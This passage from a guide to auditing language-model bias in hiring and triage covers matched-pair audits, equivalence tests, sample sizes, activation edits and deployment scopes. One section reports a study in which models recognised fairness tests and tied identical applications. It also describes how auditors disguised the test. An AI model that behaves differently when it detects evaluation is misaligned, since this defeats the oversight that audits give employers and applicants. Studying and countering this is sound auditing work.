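| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
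| Better general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Better grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Dividing each demographic weight by the weight on education removes most of the effect of random choices. Being a woman was worth 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 after it. Being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The penalty for having a disability fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

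The advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew only slightly more than the weight on education, and the difference could be due to chance. The base-model estimate for women is so uncertain that their advantage could have grown to anywhere from about 3.7 to 7.5 times its size in those models. Relative to the weight on grades or technology skills, both advantages rose by closer to half. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on every qualification.

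This weakens the claim that post-training created the preferences, but an applicant competing against an equally qualified candidate still faces their full effect, which raised women's chances from 50.6% to 53.2%. Going back to base models would not fix this, because their choices barely depend on who is qualified.

The direction of the bias also predates post-training. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, and note that a clean test would compare models before and after it. The matched pairs come close to that test. Their base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, so overcorrection may have added to the bias but cannot fully explain it. Gao and colleagues found that the direction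 of racial bias in hiring reversed between model generations, which would fit a change in post-training, although pretraining also differs between generations.

Wang and colleagues attribute the worse treatment of disabled people to the training data. In the safety part of OLMo 3's instruction data, 4.6% of 110,295 examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argue for a group's equal standing are 34% less common for disability than for gender. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares only three groups in one model's data, and many other differences between the groups could also explain the worse treatment.

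Disabled applicants with no work experience fare worst. In the matched pairs after post-training, a disabled candidate with experience would win about 48 of 100 otherwise even contests against an equally experienced rival. If neither had experience, the disabled candidate would win about 46. Employers should therefore check results most carefully for young disabled people looking for a first job.

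### Older applicants

That study did not include age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested it in ten open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. They gave a model a vacancy in one of 76 graduate occupations and two applicant profiles, and asked which applicant to interview. They varied the name and graduation year on one profile so that the applicant seemed Black or White, male or female, and either at most 35 or at least 45 years old.

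The base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. In the post-trained models, the gap was 5.7 points, and it grew in eight of the ten models. By contrast, the shift in favour of Black applicants came mostly from two models.

Bone and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible by testing OLMo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The penalty was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning (the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers), and 9.3 after the remaining stages. Supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled an existing penalty in this one model.

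Random choices could again explain part of the increase. The weight OLMo gave to matching skills rose from 1.30 to 2.38 over the same training, and its age penalty did not grow relative to that weight. But this explanation does not fit GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, because its base version already responded strongly to qualifications. Post-training raised its weight on skills by about a third and lowered its weights on job title and degree, while its age penalty rose from about 6 points to 13. In that model at least, post-training seems to have taught something new about age.

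### Why shared models make rejection harder to escape

An applicant rejected by a prejudiced recruiter may do better with another employer, but applying elsewhere is less likely to help if every employer uses a similar model.

If ten hospitals each reject half their applicants and decide independently, the chance that at least nine of them reject a given applicant is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance is 50%. Far more people are then rejected almost everywhere, even though each hospital still rejects only half its applicants.

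Bone and colleagues call this systemic exclusion. They count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person in fewer than half of 20 trials. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. (The threshold is nine models, so these are not all people whom every model rejected.)

Most of the increase came from better judgement rather than prejudice, because post-trained models agree more about who is qualified and who is not. Bone and colleagues separated the two effects by averaging each applicant's results over all eight demographic versions. The correlation between models on those averages rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. The biases do affect who gets excluded. The models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones.

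The 17.3% comes from a test in which all ten models judged the same applicant for the same vacancy against the same rival. Real jobseekers apply for different jobs and meet different competitors, so the figure doesn't estimate how many people could never find work. The exclusion rate also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of a choice, exclusion rates ran from 0.4% to 0.9% for the base models and from 47% to 55% for the post-trained ones. In both formats, post-training raised exclusion and older applicants were excluded more often. The experiment can't support conclusions beyond these two.

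### When the hiring prompt looks real

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how the content of an employer's prompt, beyond the CV and a request to be fair, affects a model's interview decisions. They took real CVs from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

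When the prompt contained little else, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Then the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. The gap in an open Mistral model rose from 2 points to 11. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

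Gaps of similar size remained when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages from Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so those passages were probably not the main cause.

A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the company details made the models more selective, which exposed a preference the easier test could not detect. In the bare setting, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. With company details, they accepted 40% to 83%. A name can only change the outcome for someone near the cutoff, as in the rankings of CV embeddings, and a stricter prompt puts more people there.

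The models' explanations did not show that names had influenced their decisions. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender. It accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of transferable experience. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and too much time in government work. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

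### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. They ran it on pairs of texts that differed only in the person's group, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction **u** along which the model represents, say, race. The midpoint between the groups on that direction is a number *b*. Whenever the model processes an application, the edit replaces each activation **v** with

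**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

If White names average 3 along this direction and Black names average 1, the edit sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 2. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the employer has to apply it every time it runs the model.

In four open models, this edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The researchers found the directions using simple invented texts, but the edit also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's or Georgetown's. Deleting applicants' names would have left that clue in place.

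The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point in two models but by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. It also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient, raising its acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% when the prompt included a company's details. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising the acceptance rate for half of the applicants would lift the overall rate by only six points. The edit probably changed something else as well, so an employer would have to reset its cutoff.

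The method needs access to a model's internal values, which customers of closed commercial models do not have. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White, male and female candidates, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They did not look for a direction for age or disability, the attributes that draw penalties in the newer studies. They also cite a less encouraging attempt by Nguyen and Tan, in which erasing race from two smaller models removed about half the bias and worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

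Later work has repeated the finding about prompts but not the internal edit. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored women higher in a Japanese hiring test even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the direction of the bias varied with the wording of the job advert. Inclusive language gave non-White candidates an advantage, while coded language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

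In the Japanese study, deleting the name removed nearly all of the advantage for women, but telling the model to ignore it did not. An employer that can only write prompts should therefore remove the name from each application before the model receives it, then check for remaining proxies, such as a college or a graduation year.

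## Testing the model in its intended use

Deleting names may work for one model and set of applications but fail for another. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, finds that audit results depend on the task, the applicants, the prompt, the proxy and the version of the model. An employer therefore can't rely on someone else's audit and has to test its own system on the decision the system will make, usually with a matched-pair audit.

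### Strong associations with little effect on decisions

An association measure would take less work than testing the model in its intended use. It scores how strongly a model links a group to a trait when no decision is being made. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether such a score predicts how a model treats people. It used Chilean surnames because some surnames in Santiago cluster in rich neighbourhoods and so suggest a person's class.

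The test used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. The rare names were a control, because elite surnames are also unusual and a model might react to that alone. For a person with each surname, eight models first divided 100 points between more and less prestigious universities, and between types of secondary school. They then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The main comparison used 192 profiles and changed only the surname on each.

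| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Decision effect, in standard deviations | Within 0.10 of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | Not shown |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | Not shown |
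| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | Not shown |

The two middle columns compare elite with common surnames. Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5.4 Nano, linked elite surnames to high status significantly more than they linked common ones. Yet in five models the effect on decisions was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. Gemini had the strongest association and no measurable effect on decisions, while Llama had one of the weakest associations and the largest lean towards elite applicants. An employer that chose Llama over Gemini because of its weaker association might have picked the worse model, although Llama's lean is small and could be due to chance.

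Across the eight models, the correlation between association score and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship is still possible. Nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, so there was very little variation for the association scores to predict. The study is good evidence that a strong association can exist without a noticeable decision effect, but it can't show how often that happens.

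The prompts also specified how much weight the models should give each kind of evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the scores. A smaller test without those weights found no difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though Mistral scored elite applicants nearly one point higher. Abdullah X had planned further checks with repeated runs and English prompts, but dropped them because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75. These results may not apply when a recruiter asks a model for an overall impression of a candidate.

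### An audit in seven steps

1. Fix the whole system: the model version, the prompt, any documents that go in with each case, the form of the answer and the cutoff. Leaving something out can hide a problem. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after they added details such as a company's description of its culture.
2. Choose the attributes to test and list the cues that reveal each one, such as names, pronouns, colleges and graduation years. Change all the cues for an attribute together, then one at a time to find the source of any effect.
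3. Build the pairs from past cases or close imitations of them. Include plenty near the cutoff.
4. Write down the largest tolerable effect and the number of pairs before running anything.
5. Run every pair through the system. Run some cases twice without changing them, and swap some names within the same group, to measure how often decisions change for unrelated reasons.
6. Count the decisions that changed in each direction, and compare the net effect with the tolerance.
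7. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt, the cutoff or the kind of people who apply.

A version of each case with no name is also worth including. In the Chilean study, Qwen scored applicants lower when the case included a surname, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would not have revealed that both lowered the score.

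Building the pairs takes care, especially if a language model writes them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) used one to add signs of group membership to neutral CVs, and warns that the model could introduce stereotyped or unrealistic details. Someone should read a sample of the altered cases before the audit starts.

Even experienced auditors can mistakenly compare different applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether rewording an instruction changed how five models rated job applicants on a five-point scale. A flaw in the schedule attached Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. As a result, one new wording seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind White ones. When the researchers compared the same applications,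 the effect of the wording was −0.01 points.

Past cases make a better test than a public benchmark because they resemble the cases the system will handle. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested hiring models on 572 English CVs and 11 job descriptions and states that its results do not certify any of the models as fair. It recommends that employers audit models using their own applicants' data.

### How large an effect to tolerate

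No audit can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the organisation has to decide how large an effect it must be able to rule out. The best unit is the number of people affected. If 5,000 women a year apply to a hospital group, an effect of two percentage points means that 100 of them miss out on an interview. The group may decide that it could not defend that number and set the limit at one point or less.

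Standard deviations are a poor unit for testing a model in its intended use. In the Chilean study, 0.10 standard deviations was about 1.7 points on Qwen's scores but only 0.12 points on DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's scores varied much less. Neither number shows how many applicants would move across a cutoff.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between audits that certify a violation, which prioritize avoiding false accusations, and audits that give early warning, which prioritize catching problems. An employer checking its own system before launch mostly needs early warning, because a missed problem would deny applicants interviews, while a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing.

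### Why "no significant difference" does not clear a model

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. If the data are unsurprising, there may be no effect, or there may be too few cases to detect one. The test of ChatGPT Health, for example, found no significant racial difference but was too small to rule out a large one. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

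*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that a large enough dataset will make any gap statistically significant, including one too small to matter.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. With a net effect *d*, a tolerance Δ and a standard error SE, a large audit passes at the 5% level if

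(*d* + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (*d* − Δ) / SE < −1.645.

The first condition rules out an effect of −Δ or below, and the second rules out an effect of +Δ or above. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. (It is 90% instead of the familiar 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.)

Suppose a yes-or-no decision changes in one direction for *b* of *n* matched pairs and in the other direction for *c*. The net effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The table applies a tolerance of two percentage points to four invented audits.

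| Pairs | Changed against women | Changed in women's favour | Net effect | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 13 | 0.5 points | −1.7 to 2.7 | Undecided |
| 4,000 | 150 | 130 | 0.5 points | −0.2 to 1.2 | Within tolerance |
| 40,000 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 0.5 points | 0.3 to 0.7 | Within tolerance, but not zero |
| 4,000 | 200 | 80 | 3.0 points | 2.3 to 3.7 | Too large |

The first three audits have the same net effect and differ only in size. An ordinary significance test would show a significant difference in the third but not in the first two, although only the first leaves open the possibility of a two-point penalty. In the third audit, the employer has passed its own test but also knows that its system slightly disadvantages women, so it should look for the cause.

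The "not shown" entries for the Chilean surnames are the same kind of result as the one in the first row. GPT-5.4 Nano's interval ran from 6.9 points against elite applicants to 4.4 in their favour, so the study could not show whether the surname mattered.

### How many pairs to run

The standard significance test for matched yes-or-no decisions is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Without a correction for small samples, its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gao and colleagues used the test in their hiring audit. In 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the applicant with a White name 953 times and only the applicant with a Black name 443 times. The acceptance rates therefore differ by 2.1 percentage points, and the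 statistic is about 186.

Most employers cannot build 24,000 pairs, and they rarely need so many. Suppose that changing the name from a man's to a woman's turns acceptance into rejection in 5% of pairs and rejection into acceptance in 3%. The total share that changes is ψ = 0.08, and the net effect is δ = 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the employer needs

*n* = [1.96 √ψ + 0.842 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ² = [0.554 + 0.238]² / 0.0004 ≈ 1,570 pairs.

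Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. A different approximation, from *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, gives about 1,540. That paper recommends using the larger figure when formulas disagree.

The test needs many more pairs if swapping the name often changes the decision. If the swap changed 28% of decisions, as it did for the Boston triage model, and the net effect were still two percentage points, the employer would need about 5,500 pairs. A pilot with a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate of how often the swap changes decisions.

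An employer that wants to show that any effect is acceptably small should plan for the larger number of pairs that an equivalence test requires. If 8% of decisions change and the true effect is zero, about 1,710 pairs give an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within two percentage points. A tolerance of one point takes four times as many, about 6,850. If the true effect is half a point, showing that it is within two points takes about 2,200 pairs.

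Some tests also need more matched pairs than others to detect the same difference. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the plain version of the test and the "mid-*p*" version have similar power, while the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less.

All these formulas assume the pairs are independent. If an auditor makes 1,570 pairs by putting different names on the same 50 CVs, the audit contains much less information than the formula assumes, because one odd CV can affect more than 30 pairs. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advert, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole adverts. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) put eight names on each CV and counted each set of eight as one observation.

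### Two errors in an audit of hiring embeddings

Treating dependent comparisons as independent can make evidence look far stronger than it is. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) used 99,000 biographies from *Bias in Bios* to audit six embedding models of the kind that match CVs to jobs. For each of 28 occupations, it calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies. It counted lower similarity as more bias, because the model was placing men and women in the same job further apart.

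The first analysis compared every man with every woman in an occupation, which gave up to 290 million comparisons. The *p*-value was practically zero even though two models differed by just 0.0046. But the comparisons were not independent, because each person appeared in many of them. For example, 300 men and 300 women make 90,000 comparisons, and each person appears in 300. Yadav corrected the error by giving each model one score per occupation and comparing the 28 scores.

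The corrected test still found a large difference for distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs. Average similarity fell from 0.776 in the original E5 model to 0.599 in the distilled version, with a drop in all 28 occupations. Fine-tuning the same model to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant gave 0.764, a drop that could be due to chance.

Trusting those similarity scores would have been the other error, because cosine similarity depends on where the embedding space is centred. Suppose a man's biography is at (10, 1) and a woman's is at (10, −1). Their similarity is 0.98. Subtracting (10, 0) from both moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which changes their similarity to −1 but leaves the distance between them the same.

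When Yadav recentred the embeddings or removed the directions in which they varied most, the difference between the distilled and original models became unstable and sometimes reversed. Distillation may therefore have changed the overall shape of the embedding space without making gender matter more.

Yadav still concludes that distillation increased bias, because a second test gave a similar result. On sentences about occupations, the distilled model scored 0.0129 for preferring stereotyped endings, compared with 0.0018 for the original. However, Yadav tested whether each score differed from zero, not whether the two scores differed from each other. On sentences about gender, the model fine-tuned to classify relevance scored higher than the distilled one (0.0142 and 0.0132), but only the distilled model's score was statistically significant. With 24 such tests and no correction for multiple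 comparisons, some results would probably be significant by chance.

Neither test involved ranking candidates. The finding is a reason to audit a distilled model with real job adverts and matched CVs, but it is not strong enough to rule out using one.

### When the impact ratio and matched pairs disagree

Testers can calculate the impact ratio from the selection rates of real applicants, without altering any applications. If a system selects 21% of women and 30% of men, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule.

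The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. With 100 women and 100 men, a difference between selection rates of 21% and 30% could easily be chance (*z* = 1.46, where 1.96 is the usual threshold). With 1,000 of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation (*z* = 4.62). *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule is not an appropriate statistical test, and that a legal case also needs evidence of a causal link.

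A model can also penalize a group and still produce a good ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for nursing posts, and more of the women are strong candidates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates selected | 240 of 400 (60%) | 276 of 600 (46%) |
| Other candidates selected | 60 of 600 (10%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| All candidates selected | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

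The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning the system selects women and men at the same rate. But if an auditor reruns the women's applications with men's names and the system treats them as it treats the men's, it selects 360 of the strong candidates and 40 of the others, 400 in all. The system's penalty therefore makes 100 women miss out on an interview. Because the women are better qualified, their selection rate should have been ten percentage points higher than the men's, but the penalty cancels out that difference.

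A matched-pair audit can also find nothing when selection rates differ by gender. Suppose the system selects 60% of strong candidates and 10% of others, whatever their gender, but 40% of the men and only 22% of the women count as strong. It then selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 0.70, and the audit finds no difference within pairs. The audit cannot show whether the employer's criteria are fair. Its definition of "strong" might count something like an unbroken career, which many women lack for reasons unrelated to nursing.

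Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separate these influences formally:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

In the first nursing example, the part that runs through qualifications is +10 points and the other two parts add up to −10. To estimate each part, the researchers generated about 60,800 CVs for five occupations from American population statistics. In these CVs, education, experience, names and home states vary with race and gender roughly as they do among real workers. An auditor who puts names on CVs at random breaks those links. Tests of eight models found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps had hidden.

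The method depends on deciding which features are legitimate. Yu and colleagues treat education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and address as proxies, but acknowledge that other divisions are possible. Someone who thinks that lost years of experience partly reflect earlier discrimination would divide the features differently and get a different answer from the same data.

### What the swap leaves in place

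Swapping the names on applications leaves other proxies for race unchanged, such as the college, sports club and postcode, so a system that passes this test may still penalise real Black applicants because of those proxies.

Some hiring models can't be tested by swapping the names on CVs. The vendor pymetrics, for example, scores applicants on how they play 12 or 16 short online games, so its models don't process a CV or a name. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions that used these scores. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

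The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model and had found no worrying gaps in an earlier analysis that combined all the positions. An employer should therefore calculate the ratio for each job as well as overall. A low ratio will not show the cause, but it can help identify which models need a closer look.

As in triage, a model that passes the name-swap test can still make poor judgements. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that several hiring models that looked fairly neutral were also bad at telling whether a CV suited the role. The audit should therefore include pairs of CVs with the same name but different qualifications, such as one with a nursing licence and one without, to check that relevant qualifications change the result.

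### Models that recognise the test

A model might behave better when the input looks like a test. To examine this, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one format, the models had to rank four copies of the same application, each with a name suggesting a different race, and they tied all four every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

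The models also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties, so the ties may not be a sign of a hidden preference. A tie is the right answer when otherwise identical applications are compared side by side, so this format cannot show how a model would treat applicants who differ.

The researchers therefore disguised the comparison. Each request contained four applications of different quality, with no matched pair among them. They rotated the names so that, over many requests, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models now described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests, and none when they judged one application at a time.

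The format of the auditor's question also affects the answer. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 74% of requests that contained no comparison between groups. An open question is a better way to check whether a model recognises a test, though the model may still recognise one without mentioning it.

With the disguised format, Vohra and Ravikiran found no demographic difference that survived correction for the number of comparisons. To check whether their analysis could detect disparities, they added artificial ones to the triage results. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Any auditor can add such a control with little effort, and it makes a finding of no disparity much more informative.

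Their prompts were short and contained no details about an employer. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under those conditions, so the result should not reassure an employer that uses a longer prompt. The first application in the list also gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. If a system compares candidates side by side, the auditor has to rotate their order.

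### When to repeat the audit

A supplier's update can reverse the direction of a model's bias. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. An employer that had corrected for the first model's bias would have made the second model's bias worse by applying the same correction.

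The employer should keep its pairs and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone edits the prompt. It should also add recent cases each time, since applicants change and a system tuned to pass a fixed set of pairs may do worse on new ones. Selection rates for each job are easy to monitor between audits. They can't prove that the system is fair, as the nursing example shows, but a sudden drop for one group is a good reason to rerun the pairs early.

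## Limiting the use and settling who is responsible

An audit result applies only to the use the auditor tested. If a hospital audits a tool for assessing nursing job applications and a manager then uses it to decide whom to promote, the audit does not cover those promotion decisions. The organisation therefore needs a written limit on what the system may be used for, and a named person responsible for making sure it is followed.

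### Writing a deployment scope

A deployment scope states which decisions, people and inputs an organisation has approved a system for, and how autonomously the system may act. It should be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether a particular use is allowed. "Supports recruitment" is too vague, because it could cover anything from correcting the spelling in a job advert to rejecting applicants.

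Suppose a hospital wants a language model to save its recruiters time. It decides that the model may pick out the qualifications an applicant states but may not rank people. The scope might look like this:

| Part of the scope | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted decision | None. The tool fills in a checklist, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. |
| Population | Adults who apply for nursing posts at this hospital with a CV in English |
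| Inputs | The text of the CV, after software has removed the name, photograph, address and date of birth. No cover letters, social media or earlier applications |
| Outputs | "Stated", "not stated" or "unclear" for each of eight requirements in the job advert, with the sentence from the CV that supports the answer. No score, total or recommendation |
| Autonomy | The tool cannot reject, sort or filter. Recruiters open every application, in random order. |
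| Excluded uses | Ranking, judging "fit", predicting performance, pay, promotion, and any post outside nursing |
| Stopping conditions | Errors in six or more CVs in a monthly check of 200, an audit that finds a gap between groups above the hospital's limit, or any sign that staff are sorting applicants by the checklist |
| Events that require a new review | A new model version, prompt, requirement, language or type of post, or several similar complaints |
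| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can switch the tool off without asking anyone |

A stopping condition needs a number, because a condition such as "if accuracy becomes unacceptable" would leave the decision to people who have come to depend on the tool. Suppose the tool missed a stated qualification in 1% of CVs when the hospital tested it. The hospital could then stop using the tool if a check of 200 CVs found six or more such errors. If the error rate were still 1%, that would happen by chance in only about one check in 60. If the rate had risen to 5%, it would happen in 94% of checks.

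Extraction is safer than ranking mainly because a recruiter can check the result. Comparing "nursing licence: stated" with the quoted sentence takes a few seconds, whereas nobody can tell whether an embedding model's score of 0.712 is right by looking at it.

The model may still overlook qualifications that applicants describe in unusual ways, which would mostly affect nurses who trained abroad. If it missed the licences of 1% of locally trained nurses and 5% of those trained abroad, and recruiters took "not stated" at face value, foreign-trained nurses would lose interviews to this error five times as often. Recruiters should therefore read the CV themselves whenever the checklist marks an item "not stated". The checklist itself may also be unfair, for instance if it asks for five unbroken years on a ward. Recruiters might still rank applicants by counting the ticks, so the tool shows no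 total.

A scope also limits only the tools it names. According to *BiasLab* (2026), practitioners increasingly ask general-purpose models to summarise candidates, draft screening criteria or rank applicants. The hospital needs a rule for the chatbots already on its recruiters' computers, or the ranking it banned in one program will continue in another. It should not ask a chatbot to decide what that rule should be, because the models in that study uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

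### Model cards, usage policies and restricted inputs

The list of excluded uses can start from the developer's documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, giving its intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results for different groups of people. A good card saves a buyer a lot of work, but the paper gave examples and did not test whether cards change what people do with models. A card also cannot prevent the uses it excludes. CLIP's card rules out every deployed use, but anyone can download the model.

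A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy by cutting off customers who break the rules. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in employment and medicine without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review certain high-risk outputs, including some in healthcare and employment.

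Such rules are hard to enforce. A request to compare ten CVs looks the same whether a recruiter will study the answer or copy it, and the maker of an open-weight model may never see the request. Both policies also rely on human review, so they protect applicants only as well as the reviewers do.

There is better evidence for restricting a model's inputs. Removing gender from synthetic CVs brought a biased model's top hundred candidates much closer to an even split between men and women, and gender-neutral notes removed the average gap between men and women in the Boston triage model. Restricting inputs also works without human monitoring, since a model cannot use a photograph it never receives. However, the remaining inputs can still act as proxies for what was removed, and some decisions need the removed information, such as when a patient may have an ectopic pregnancy.

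### Utah's short list of acne treatments

An organisation can restrict outputs in the same way. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system takes facial images and structured clinical data and can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. It offers topical treatments such as creams but no oral drugs, and does not cover severe acne.

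Oversight loosens in three stages. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily after they are issued. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The short list limits the harm a wrong answer can do, but it does not make the answers right, or equally right for everyone. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but the rate could be lower for patients with darker skin, because redness is harder to see on darker skin in a photograph.

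The first stage is too small to settle this. If *n* patients pass through without a serious error, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 patients that is 3%, and for 500 it is 0.6%. If only ten of the first 100 have dark skin, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26% even if all ten results are good. That risk may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would not be for emergency triage, so a hospital that copied the design for triage would need much larger stages, with separate counts for each group it was worried about.

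Stages protect patients better when the system must meet a standard before moving to the next one. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate with doctors above 98% on the first 250 decisions, which doctors review in advance, and above 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still meet it about one time in eight, but would almost certainly fail the second. Patients go straight to a human clinician if they ask to or if they show certain signs, including suicidal thoughts and pregnancy.

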